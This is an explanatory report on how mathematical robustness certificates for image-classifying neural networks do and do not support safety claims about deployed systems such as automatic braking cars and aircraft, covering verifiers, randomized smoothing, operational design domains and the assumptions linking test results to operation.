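# From neural-network robustness claims to system safety: assumptions about inputs and operating environments

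## What does a robustness claim say, and what does a safety claim need?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets by fitting the function to examples. Such networks recognise objects in camera images for cars, drones and aircraft. Altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can change the network's output. Researchers have developed ways to measure this well-known weakness and, for some networks and some changes, to prove that it is absent. They express their results as robustness claims. A robustness claim is a statement that a network's output stays correct or unchanged for a defined set of changes to its input.

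A safety claim, unlike a robustness claim, concerns a whole system in the place where people use it, and it holds only if the system does not cause unacceptable harm there. In a car with automatic braking, the system includes the trained network, the camera, the control software, the brakes, the car itself and the people in and around it. A correct proof about the network may not support the safety claim, because the proof covers small changes to particular images, while the harm depends on which images the camera captures on the road and on what the car then does.

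### Local robustness

A classifier is a function f that assigns each input x one label from a fixed list. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), the international standard on proving robustness mathematically, gives the example of a network that computes a probability for each label ("car", "airplane") from pixel intensities and returns the most probable label. The input space is the set of all inputs f accepts. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, so the space of such images has 150,528 dimensions. Almost every point in it looks like static.

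A perturbation is a change to an input. It counts as small if it moves the input no further than a chosen radius ε, under a chosen measure of distance. The perturbation ball around an input x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. Under the L∞ distance, every number in the input may change at once, but none by more than ε. Brightness values run from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 lets each of them move by up to two steps. Under the L2 distance, which is ordinary straight-line distance, ε limits the combined size of the changes, so a larger change to one number leaves less room to change the others. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, illustrate an L2 radius of 1.0 as enough to move one pixel by 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

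Local robustness at x, in its worst-case form, is the condition

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

A single exception, known as an adversarial example, makes the condition false. The probabilistic form replaces "every" with a share:

R(x, ε) = Pr[ f(X′) = f(x) ], where X′ is a random input from the ball.

R is the probability that a random input in the ball keeps the label. It is 1 if practically all inputs keep the label, and 0.999 if one in a thousand loses it. Choosing an input at random requires a distribution, and Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) weight each input by how likely it is to occur in use, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. They prefer this probabilistic form to a worst-case one because every practical application tolerates some risk and hardly any network is robust in the worst case at all its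 inputs. Whether they are right depends on what produces the perturbation. An attacker who can choose the pixels needs only one input that loses the label, however rare such inputs are. If the perturbation is sensor noise, the share of inputs that lose the label matters.

Both forms are local, because each claim concerns only one x. ISO/IEC list this as a drawback, since the guarantee holds for the given test sample and does not extend to other samples in the dataset. A global property would cover all possible inputs. Engineers can write one down where each input number has a meaning, as in ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks whose five inputs describe the aircraft's state. A single pixel value has no such meaning. To write a global property about pedestrians, engineers would have to specify which combinations of 150,528 numbers show a pedestrian, which is the task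 they train the network to perform.

The balls are also very small compared with ordinary changes in a scene. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole image, and a pedestrian who takes one step changes hundreds of pixels completely. Some researchers instead define perturbation sets in physical terms, such as all the views from a slightly displaced camera. In one such verification benchmark, the displacement is only a hundredth of a millimetre.

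### Proofs, smoothing and attacks

A formal verifier is a program that tries to prove the worst-case condition for a given network, input and ε. The leading tools use bound propagation. They start from the interval in which each input number may lie and compute, layer by layer, limits that are certain to contain every value the network could produce. If the lower limit on the correct label's score exceeds the upper limit on every other label's score, no input in the ball can change the answer. The limits are usually wider than the true range. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example in which a and b each lie between −1 and 1. The expression (a + b) + (a − b) equals 2a, so it lies between −2 and 2, but a method that treats the two brackets as independent computes limits of −4 and 4. The extra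 width never leads to a false proof, so the method is sound, but it can leave a true property unproved, so the method is incomplete. A complete verifier removes the extra width by splitting the problem into cases and recomputing the limits for each one. In the worst case the number of cases grows exponentially with the size of the network, so a run with a time limit ends in a proof, a counterexample or no answer. For large networks, according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), tool builders usually settle for sound but incomplete methods.

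Randomized smoothing takes another route. Cohen and colleagues leave the network f as it is and build a new classifier g on top of it. To classify x, g adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of x, runs f on each copy and returns the most common label. A small shift of x moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so a label with a large majority cannot lose it. Suppose f returns the top label with probability at least p₁ and any other label with probability at most p₂. Then the output of g is constant within the L2 radius

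R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01 the radius is about 1.16. Nothing in the argument depends on the architecture of f, which is why smoothing reached large networks early. But nobody can compute p₁ exactly. A sample of noisy copies supplies a lower limit for it, so the certificate holds only with a probability 1 − α that the user picks in advance. The certificate also belongs to g, so the product has to run g, with its many passes per image. And noise costs accuracy. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0, while plain accuracy fell from 67% to 44%. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, soften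 the trade-off by choosing the noise strength separately for each image, for about 60% more computation.

Attack-based testing searches directly for a counterexample. A typical attack works out which small change to the pixels would most lower the score of the correct label, makes that change, and repeats, staying inside the ball. One success refutes the worst-case claim at x, but a failed attack does not prove it. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) rejects outright the common inference from "the attack found nothing" to "the model is robust". Many defences that withstood the attacks of their day fell to stronger ones. Attacks take little computation, though, and verifiers use them as a first stage. The tool in *Veriphi* (2026) attacks for up to ten seconds by default and begins a proof only if that fails.

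A milder kind of test applies ordinary disturbances, such as motion blur or dead pixels. In *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, Awadid and Robert describe the procedure used by the French research programme Confiance.ai. The engineer sets the largest tolerable loss of performance, applies a disturbance of a given intensity to the test images, and compares performance on the disturbed and clean images. If the loss is slightly too large, the engineer lowers the intensity and tries again. Such a test can use blur of realistic strength, far outside the balls that verifiers check, but it provides evidence only about the disturbances the engineer chose to try.

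### What "60% certified accuracy" means

Papers usually summarise many local results in one number. A certified accuracy of 60% at radius ε means that, for 60% of the images in one test set, the network gives the correct label and a verifier has proved that no perturbation within ε changes that label. With smoothing, a certificate that holds with high probability replaces the proof.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports almost exactly this number for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The network labels 85.37% of 10,000 test images correctly, and the verifier proved robustness at ε = 2/255 for 60.28%. It reached its 1,000-second limit without an answer on another 14.33%, so the true robust share lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. A narrower network in the same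 comparison has a certified accuracy of 66.04% and 6.58% timeouts, so its true share lies between 66.04% and 72.62%. The narrower network is easier to verify, but because the ranges overlap, these results don't show which network is more robust.

The 60% is a share of the 10,000 photographs, not the probability that the network will classify the next image correctly. It can be used to predict results on new images only if they come from the same source as the photographs, in the same proportions. If none of the photographs were taken in fog, the figure is no evidence of how the network performs in fog. The figure also depends on the radius. For networks trained to resist ε = 8/255, certified accuracy on the same photographs is about 35%.

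### How large a network can be

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that exact verification had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (intermediate values), and that only smoothing had worked on ImageNet. The yearly competition VNN-COMP shows how much the tools have improved since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks; eleven teams entered in 2026. The table gives results from 2026 for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

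| Networks | Parameters | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Binarized networks, traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

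Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The result for the 138-million-parameter network is less impressive than it looks, because it covers only 18 properties, some of which let only a single pixel vary. Properties of vision transformers, a newer architecture, are hard to prove even at a two-thousandth of that size. One other tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer properties, but that benchmark can hardly expose a false proof because its designers had removed nearly every case with a counterexample. ACT also returned ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks. The entry closest to a pedestrian detector is a cut-down version of the object detector YOLO that works on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The winner proved 66 of its 72 properties, each requiring that at least one predicted box still identifies the same object.

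A robustness property reported as "proved" may still fail in the deployed network. Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, whereas the chip in a car rounds at every step. Tools that check the code itself, including its rounding, reach their limit at networks of 64 to 512 neurons, according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). Verifiers can also contain errors. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) ran them on problems with known answers and found numerical tolerance issues and implementation bugs.

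### What a safety claim needs

A classifier that outputs "dog" for every input satisfies the worst-case condition at every x and for every ε, and its R is always 1. It is as robust as a network can be, but useless. Dong and colleagues use this case to argue that robustness can support a claim of reliability only if it is measured against the true label, and they call this stricter property astuteness. Certified accuracy already requires the prediction to match the true label, so the "dog" classifier scores 10% on CIFAR-10 at any radius, because a tenth of the test images show dogs.

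The repair assumes that every input in the ball should have the same label as its centre. Dong and colleagues rely on the observation that, in real image datasets, pictures with different true labels lie at least 2r apart, where r is normally three to seven times the ε in common use. This pattern holds in the datasets people have examined, but it is not guaranteed to hold in others.

Even correct labels do not guarantee that a system is safe. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm, such as a car that fails to brake for a person in its path. Failing to detect that person is harmless when the car is parked. Errors also differ in severity. Misclassifying a red traffic light as green can kill someone, while misclassifying a green one as red mostly wastes time. Studying perturbation balls does not identify hazards or show how severe each error is. Engineers look for hazards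 with methods such as HAZOP (hazard and operability study), in which a team of specialists applies guide words such as "no", "too much" and "too little" to each intended function. For automatic braking, the team would consider no braking, braking too hard, and braking too weakly to stop in time.

A safety case is a document that connects hazards to evidence through a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. British regulation requires one for nuclear installations. The argument starts with a claim about the whole system and divides it into narrower claims until each rests on evidence. A robustness proof supports one of the claims near the bottom, about a single component.

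For vehicles, the "stated environment" is usually an operational design domain (ODD), which states the conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, for which the makers designed the system. Separate standards cover how to write one. ISO/IEC define a related concept for the network's inputs, the domain, which is the set of possible inputs characterised by attributes of the environment. In their example of a face-recognition camera, faces must be at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% of the face visible.

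An ODD specifies which conditions the system must handle, but not how often each occurs. The operational profile describes this frequency as the probability distribution of the inputs that a component receives in use. Two identical cars with the same ODD can have quite different profiles if one owner commutes at noon and the other at night. The profile and the set of inputs on which the component errs together determine the failure probability λ, the chance that the component errs on the next input.

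Nobody knows the operational profile exactly, so the evidence rests on an assumed distribution P, while in operation the system actually encounters a distribution Q. Distribution shift is any difference between the two, such as more night driving than expected, a new camera or a foggier winter. The ε in a robustness claim does not limit the size of this shift. For example, one traffic-sign network in the 2026 competition, trained on German signs, correctly labelled 96.45% of German test images, 88.17% of Belgian ones and 81.50% of Chinese ones, even though the test kept only the kinds of sign that the foreign collections share with the German one.

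### The braking example

The calculations in later sections use one example, in which all the numbers are invented. A car has a camera and a network that detects pedestrians in the camera's images. When the network reports a pedestrian in the car's path, the control software applies the brakes. An encounter occurs when a pedestrian is in the car's path, and a miss is an encounter in which the network reports no pedestrian.

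| Condition | Misses | Assumed share of encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 in 10,000 | 80% |
| Night | 1 in 1,000 | 19.9% |
| Fog | 1 in 20 | 0.1% |

The middle column describes the component, and the component's makers can estimate it by testing the network on enough images from each condition. A certificate for a daytime photograph bears only on the first row of that column, and it rules out only misses caused by tiny pixel changes to that photograph. The right-hand column is the assumed distribution P, reduced to three conditions. It describes where and when people will drive the car, which no experiment on the network can determine.

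## Which assumptions carry a result about a network over to a working system?

The makers of the braking car can measure how often the network misses a pedestrian in test images, but they want to know how often it will miss one on the road. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, set out what has to be true before a test result becomes a fact about the road. They write about cyber-physical systems, which are machines such as cars and drones whose software controls physical equipment. An abstract guarantee, in their terms, is a property of a model and of the data that engineers prepared before the system went into use. Engineers can establish it by a proof or a computation, without a car. An operational guarantee is a property of the real system in its real environment, and events could show it to be false. An assumption links the two:

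(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies".

| Symbol | Meaning | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| m | the model | the pedestrian network as a mathematical function |
| x | offline data and other prepared material | labelled night-time test images |
| Ĝ | abstract guarantee | the network misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in those images |
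| w | the real system | the car, with its camera, computer and brakes |
| e | conditions in operation | dark streets and the people on them |
| G | operational guarantee | the network in the car misses at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrians it meets at night |
| u | all four together: (w, e, m, x) | the car on the street, paired with the network and images from the laboratory |
| A | assumption | the images in the car come from the same distribution as the test images |

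If A is false, the test is no longer a reason to think the car misses very few pedestrians, though that may still be true. Li and colleagues also require that an assumption could turn out either true or false, which excludes statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably". They call an assumption a necessary condition for the guarantee, but their formula requires all the assumptions together to be sufficient. An engineer who writes down five true assumptions and overlooks a sixth has not established G. G in the table is only a claim about misses, so a claim that the car stops in time needs further assumptions about the brakes and the road surface.

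The assumption A may also be uncertain. Peper, Miao and colleagues therefore give it a probability in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025). They record runs of a camera-guided system in one environment and build a model that contains an interval for the probability of each perception error. A model checker, a program that examines all the behaviour a model allows, then computes an upper limit β on the chance of an unsafe run. Next they record runs in a new environment and calculate the probability that the error rates there fall inside the intervals. If that probability is 1 − γ, they conclude with confidence 1 − γ that the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β. Wider intervals make the assumption more likely to hold but weaken the safety guarantee. In two small simulated tasks, the method reliably distinguished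 familiar environments from shifted ones. However, it needs representative runs from the new environment.

### Which assumptions researchers state

Li and colleagues also surveyed the assumptions that researchers write down. They found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees in 104 papers from 2014 to 2024. Of these papers, 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, which means checking and correcting a system while it operates.

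The survey used grounded theory, a social-science method that derives categories from the material instead of fixing them in advance. In the first step, open coding, the researchers marked each guarantee, the assumptions behind it and any statement about what happens if an assumption fails. They searched for phrases such as "assume", "given" and "provided that", and tried to write each assumption as a formula. In the second step, axial coding, they merged their initial labels into 14 tags for assumptions, nine for guarantees and 21 for the kinds of notation the formulas needed. In the third step, selective coding, they sorted the 14 assumption tags into four categories. One assumption can carry several tags, so the shares below are shares of the 637 tags applied.

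| Category | What it includes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | how the model simplifies the system, how faithful it is, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | surroundings, human behaviour, faults, fixed tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
| Physical | physics, limits of motors and brakes, starting states, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | sensing and perception | 8.5% |

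Safety was the most common guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee tags, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the support for safety than of the support for performance or feasibility (the claim that a workable plan exists). Assumptions about neural networks were rare under every kind of guarantee, even where the systems used networks. Those that researchers did state usually concerned training, or a limit on how fast the output can change with the input. Most treated the network as just another smooth function. The survey cites work by Yang and Ozay as an example of an explicit sensing assumption. Their safety guarantee holds only if at most k measurements are missing in every window of m, which an engineer can check against a log.

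Li and colleagues make four recommendations:

- Researchers should say whether a guarantee depends on the system's starting state, and if so describe the set of permitted starting states and test how much its size matters.
- They should state what they require of sensors and perception, such as limits on noise and delay or a minimum detection rate for safety-critical objects, and report how the result changes when those requirements loosen.
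- For neural networks they should report basic numbers, such as a bound on how fast the output can change, and benchmarks should include variants in which only the network differs.
- They should separate two sources of chance, the data collection D and the course of events in operation Ω, in a statement of the form Pr_D[ Pr_Ω[guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

With α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the last statement means that if the makers repeated their data collection many times, in at least 95% of the repetitions, the guarantee would hold on at least 999 of every 1,000 runs.

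The survey acknowledges most of its limits. The tags were assigned by hand, and two people coded only a 10–20% sample. The broadest tag, "system abstraction", accounts for 35.5% of all tags and may include assumptions that belong under sensing or networks. The search terms probably favoured work on modelling and verification over studies of perception and deployment. Researchers may also leave out assumptions because of page limits. The 8.5% therefore describes what researchers publish, and the engineers of a real car may check much more.

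A typical robustness claim, such as 60% certified accuracy at radius ε, leaves at least six assumptions unstated.

### The test points represent operation

Certified accuracy predicts performance on the road only as well as the test images represent what the car will meet there. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a finite test set is the only access to the input distribution. Suppose the makers of the braking car photographed pedestrians at crossings, while the car mostly meets them stepping out between parked vehicles. Ten times as many photographs of crossings would make the estimate more precise but no more relevant to those encounters.

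Even with faster verification, somebody who knows how people will use the system has to decide which inputs are relevant. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a way of checking many perturbation balls together, but the method takes its set of inputs as given.

### The perturbation set matches real disturbances

Small perturbation balls do not cover fog or, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), rotation or changes of background colour. Enlarging the ball until it contains the foggy or dark version of an image does not solve this, because a network that works at night may still fail on other images in the ball. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) points out that a ball large enough to contain a night-time image also contains images that no camera could produce.

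Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, define the set of images by camera movement instead. When a camera views a flat surface, such as a runway or a traffic sign, geometry determines how each pixel changes as the camera shifts or turns. Durand and colleagues compute limits on those changes and pass them to a verifier. One network they examined indicates to a pilot whether the runway is visible. They could certify it on only 16% of test images for shifts of 10 cm, and on 1% for rotations of 1°. For traffic-sign networks from the verification competition, they certified no images under rotations of up to 5° or shifts of up to a metre, although 178 runs hit the time limit. An uncertified image does not necessarily mean that the network fails, because the computed limits also admit some images that no camera movement produces.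 The runway network's makers also had not trained it for robustness. Still, an aircraft on approach moves by far more than 10 cm, and a pixel-ball certificate gives no assurance about that movement.

Ghalan and colleagues looked for a realistic perturbation set for small networks that steer a simulated car. They first tried a standard physical formula for fog, which reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well (R² = 0.848, where 1 would be a perfect fit). But the formula's fog changed the network's output far more than the simulator's fog did. A perturbation set can therefore resemble the real disturbance and still be wrong if it affects the network differently. They settled on blending a clear rendering of a view with a rendering of the same view in fog, at night or in low sun. A number s between 0 and 1 sets the strength, and a verifier bounds the steering error over all strengths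 at once.

On a simulated city road, the network trained only in clear weather had an average steering error of 0.69 times the tolerable amount in full-strength fog and 0.37 times in full-strength low sun, so it would have passed a check at full strength alone. The worst errors were at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the tolerable amount at s = 0.41 in fog and 1.87 times at s = 0.60 in low sun. In simulated driving the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions, which Ghalan and colleagues attribute to the intermediate strengths. But the laps used the full-strength renderings, where the calculated error was within tolerance. The calculation may instead have missed something about driving, such as the unfamiliar views that appear once the car starts to drift. The blends also reproduce real conditions imperfectly. Halfway between a clear image and a night image, for example,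 the headlights are half on, which is not what dusk looks like.

### The true label is constant inside the ball

Certified accuracy rests on the assumption that every input in a ball has the same true label as the input at its centre, which is false for large balls. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways with the same L∞ size. The picture still showed a rose hip after noise, motion blur or a change of colour saturation, but it showed something else after the fourth change. Any L∞ ball around the original that includes the three harmless versions also includes the fourth, so a network that labels the original correctly and is robust on that ball must mislabel the fourth.

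Their changes were very large, up to 240 of 255 brightness steps. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) examined radii that verifiers actually use. It defines an oracle as a function O that assigns to each image the set of labels a domain expert would accept. A sloppy handwritten digit might get {0, 6}. When a verifier finds a counterexample x′, an image in the ball to which the network gives a new label, the counterexample is a false positive if that label is in O(x′), because an expert would accept the network's answer. Otherwise it is a true positive.

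Experts could not inspect thousands of images, so Afzal and colleagues used panels of other networks instead, with nine for MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits) and 13 for CIFAR-10. A label counted as acceptable if about 30% of the panel chose it. For one digit network at ε = 0.03, the panel classed 48 of 695 counterexamples as false positives, or 6.9%. For one CIFAR-10 network, it classed 12 of 615 as false positives, or 1.95%. Afzal and colleagues then checked these two sets by hand. In the digit set, 13 of the 48 were genuine violations, and 44 of the other 647 counterexamples were false positives. That makes 79 false positives in 695, or 11.4%, although the paper reports 12.86%. The same count for the CIFAR-10 network gives 35 in 615, or 5.7%.

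Afzal and colleagues also reran the verifier on the digit network with a looser requirement that let the network give any label the panel had accepted for the original image. False positives fell to 22 of 682. The number of images with a proof of robustness rose only from 294 to 307, while genuine violations rose from 616 to 660, apparently because many of the false alarms had hidden a real counterexample in the same ball. Afzal and colleagues conclude that the usual definition of robustness is too strict. Their numbers support that, but loosening the definition changed the verdict on very few images.

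Making a network look more robust than it is is more dangerous than a false positive, which makes it look less robust. For example, adding a pedestrian in dark clothes to an image of an empty road at night could change each pixel by at most eight brightness steps. The new image would then lie inside a ball of radius 8/255 around the original. If a verifier proves that the network answers "no pedestrian" throughout the ball, it has proved that the network will miss this person. The finding that images with different labels lie far apart does not rule this out, because it concerns only the photographs already in a dataset.

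### Successive inputs are independent

Tests usually count each image as a separate trial, but a camera in a car takes many pictures of the same object. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracker, the software that keeps a record of detected objects, drops the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. Suppose the detector misses the vehicle in 1% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance that 14 given frames are all misses is 10⁻²⁸. If whatever hides the vehicle in the first frame also hides it in the other 13, the chance is 1 in 100.

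Long runs of errors occur in practice. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an object that a detector missed for about 16 seconds and a false detection that lasted 19 seconds, or 39 frames. These are selected cases, so they don't show how common such runs are, but they rule out treating errors in successive frames as independent.

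Dependence also weakens the test evidence. According to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), when the data in a sample are not independent, the measured error may approach the true error more slowly than the standard theorems guarantee, or never reach it. Ten thousand frames of the same 50 pedestrians can provide little more evidence than 50 independent tests.

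### The sensor and preprocessing are those tested

A lens, a sensor, software that crops and shrinks the image, and a chip that runs the network all sit between the street and the network's answer. A certificate covers the network's input only in the form the verifier received. For instance, the proofs of Durand and colleagues assume that the lens's distortion is known, so a replacement lens with a different distortion would undermine them. Ghalan and colleagues checked at each position on the route that the verifier's images were the same ones the network had received during the drive.

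The deployed network may also differ from the verified one because of floating-point arithmetic, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World*, or because of the compiler that translates it into fast code for a particular chip. *ProCerDCL* (2026) compares compiled networks with their originals on random inputs from small balls around test inputs. In 817 of 840 combinations of test input and compiler, the method certified that the two versions disagreed on fewer than 1 in 1,000 random inputs. The median disagreement rate was about 4 in 10,000 for one compiler and 0.7 in 10,000 for the other. The braking network's daytime miss rate is only 1 in 10,000, so even disagreements this rare could matter if they turned detections into misses. The certified rates also hold only for the distribution of random inputs used in the test.

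### The system's own actions do not change what it sees

The images in a test set do not depend on the network's outputs. But on the road, a car that brakes late is closer to the pedestrian when the camera takes its next picture, so one error changes the inputs that follow. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* gives a simpler example, in which an operator uses predictions of network congestion to reroute traffic and the rerouting makes the predictions wrong.

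## How can the operating environment be described and tied to the network's inputs?

The makers of the braking car describe its surroundings in words such as "night" and "fog", but the network receives a list of 150,528 numbers. A safety argument needs a description that people can check and a way to tell which lists of numbers fit it. Engineers usually start with the words because drivers, regulators and test teams all have to understand them.

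### Writing an ODD

Under SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, an ODD can restrict the weather, place and time of day, and can require certain features of the road or traffic to be present or absent. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (ISO 34503, 2023) adds a common list of attributes and rules for writing statements about them. The attributes fall into three groups. Scenery covers whatever stays in place, including lanes, junctions, signs, the road surface, traffic lights and movable bridges. Environmental conditions include weather, particles in the air, lighting and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

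A statement includes a range of values, excludes it, or makes it depend on another attribute. A short ODD for the braking car, with invented values, could look like this:

| Group | Attribute | Rule | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type | Include | urban streets, rural roads |
| Scenery | Road type | Exclude | motorways |
| Environment | Light | Include | daylight, dusk, night |
| Environment | Rainfall | Include | 0–10 mm per hour |
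| Environment | Snowfall | Exclude | any |
| Environment | Visibility | Include | 50 m or more |
| Dynamic | Car's speed | Include | 0–60 km/h |
| Dynamic | Car's speed | Conditional | at most 30 km/h if visibility is below 100 m |
| Dynamic | Pedestrians | Include | adults and children, standing, walking or running |

An included range covers every combination of its values with those of the other included ranges. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) explain this rule in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, for a table format they adapted from ISO's. This ODD therefore contains a child running across an unlit rural road, at night and in heavy rain, in front of a car travelling at 60 km/h, even if nobody on the team thought of that scene. The table has no row for clothing, so by ISO's convention its makers assume that clothing makes no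 difference to the system. Werner and colleagues add that developers must check such assumptions.

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain* (2024) objects to the common phrase "ODD taxonomy" because ISO's list classifies operating conditions in general, while an ODD belongs to one vehicle and changes with every change of sensor or design. If the makers fit a cheaper camera that performs poorly in the dark, the ODD shrinks even though the town stays the same. ISO calls the conditions in the place where people will use the car the target operational domain. A town with two weeks of snow a year has snow in its target domain, so the braking car needs a fallback for when snow begins to fall. The need for a fallback is also why ISO wants objective boundaries, since a program can compare visibility with 50 m but cannot apply a rule about "light fog". ISO concedes that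 no practical ODD will cover everything in the target domain.

Like any ODD, the table doesn't show how often each condition occurs. Under the assumed shares, 100 of every 100,000 encounters happen in fog, and the network misses about five of those pedestrians. An owner in a river valley might stay within the same ODD but have 2,000 of every 100,000 encounters in fog, with about 100 misses.

### Aviation's two levels

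EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes operating conditions at two levels in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance. The operational domain covers the whole system, much as an ODD does for a car. EASA uses the term ODD only for the machine-learning part, which consists of the trained model and the software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. This report calls the lower-level description the machine-learning ODD.

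EASA added the lower level because system-level conditions lack the detail engineers need to choose training data. For a camera, the extra parameters include brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. In the braking car, "rain of 5 mm per hour" might become a range of contrast values and a number of drops on the lens. A range can be narrower than in the operational domain if the model performs well enough in only part of that domain. Occasionally it is wider, because training on a broader range can improve the model.

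*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) classifies the individual data points that a system can encounter. Its parameters cover the environment, operation (such as altitude and speed) and system health (such as whether the system must keep working after a sensor fails). A description can also include how often values occur, where relevant. The paper was written with a joint aviation standard in mind, which is still a draft according to the responsible working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG 114*.

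The main example is a machine-learning function for take-off, whose domain is defined by altitude and Mach number (speed divided by the speed of sound). The machine-learning part has to handle Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. Because there are too few data on take-offs below sea level, the engineers restrict the trained model itself to altitudes of 0 feet and above. The software around the model has to prevent inputs with lower altitudes from reaching it.

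| Kind of data point | Meaning | Example, for the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | inside the domain | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Feasible corner case | several parameters at their limits, inside the domain | Mach 0.4 at 0 feet |
| Infeasible corner case | several parameters at their limits, in a combination that does not occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where no runway exists |
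| Outlier | outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 feet |
| Inlier | a processing error has moved the point into the domain | 20,000 feet recorded as 2,000 |
| Novelty | inside the domain only because its description lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

A point's category can depend on the level. The take-off at −1,300 feet is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the machine-learning part as a whole. The specification can also be wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off, so the makers must either exclude them or extend the domain, for instance to Mach 0.5. Otherwise, the system will receive inputs outside its specification.

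Outliers are comparatively easy to catch, because a program can compare the altitude with its limit. Inliers and novelties pass that check. In the warm-air example, temperature is not a parameter, so the model responds as it would to a different speed. Similarly, the braking car's ODD has no row for the height of the sun, so low sun shining straight into the camera counts as "daylight", although Ghalan and colleagues found their largest steering errors in low sun.

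Kaakai and colleagues suggest comparing independent inputs to find inliers. They are less hopeful about novelties, arguing that if engineers could detect one during operation, they would already have made the relevant feature a parameter. They mention one exception, a novelty that pushes the output outside its permitted range. Their argument goes too far, since a detector could flag an image as unfamiliar even if no one had named the unfamiliar feature.

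### A collision-avoidance case

Werner and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), turned EASA's two levels into a procedure. Developers describe the intended use, define the operational domain, work out which functions will use machine learning, derive a machine-learning ODD for each, and then choose the model's inputs. They tried the procedure on PYCASX, a research system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. PYCASX uses neural networks to compress the very large advice tables of the ACAS X family. One network gives vertical advice ("climb") and another gives horizontal advice ("turn").

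The table defining the operational domain has 37 rows. The domain includes one class of airspace, altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and speeds up to 600 knots, and it excludes adverse weather. Even a table this detailed can fail to match the system's intended use. The system is meant for European airspace, but the rows for latitude and longitude cover the whole globe.

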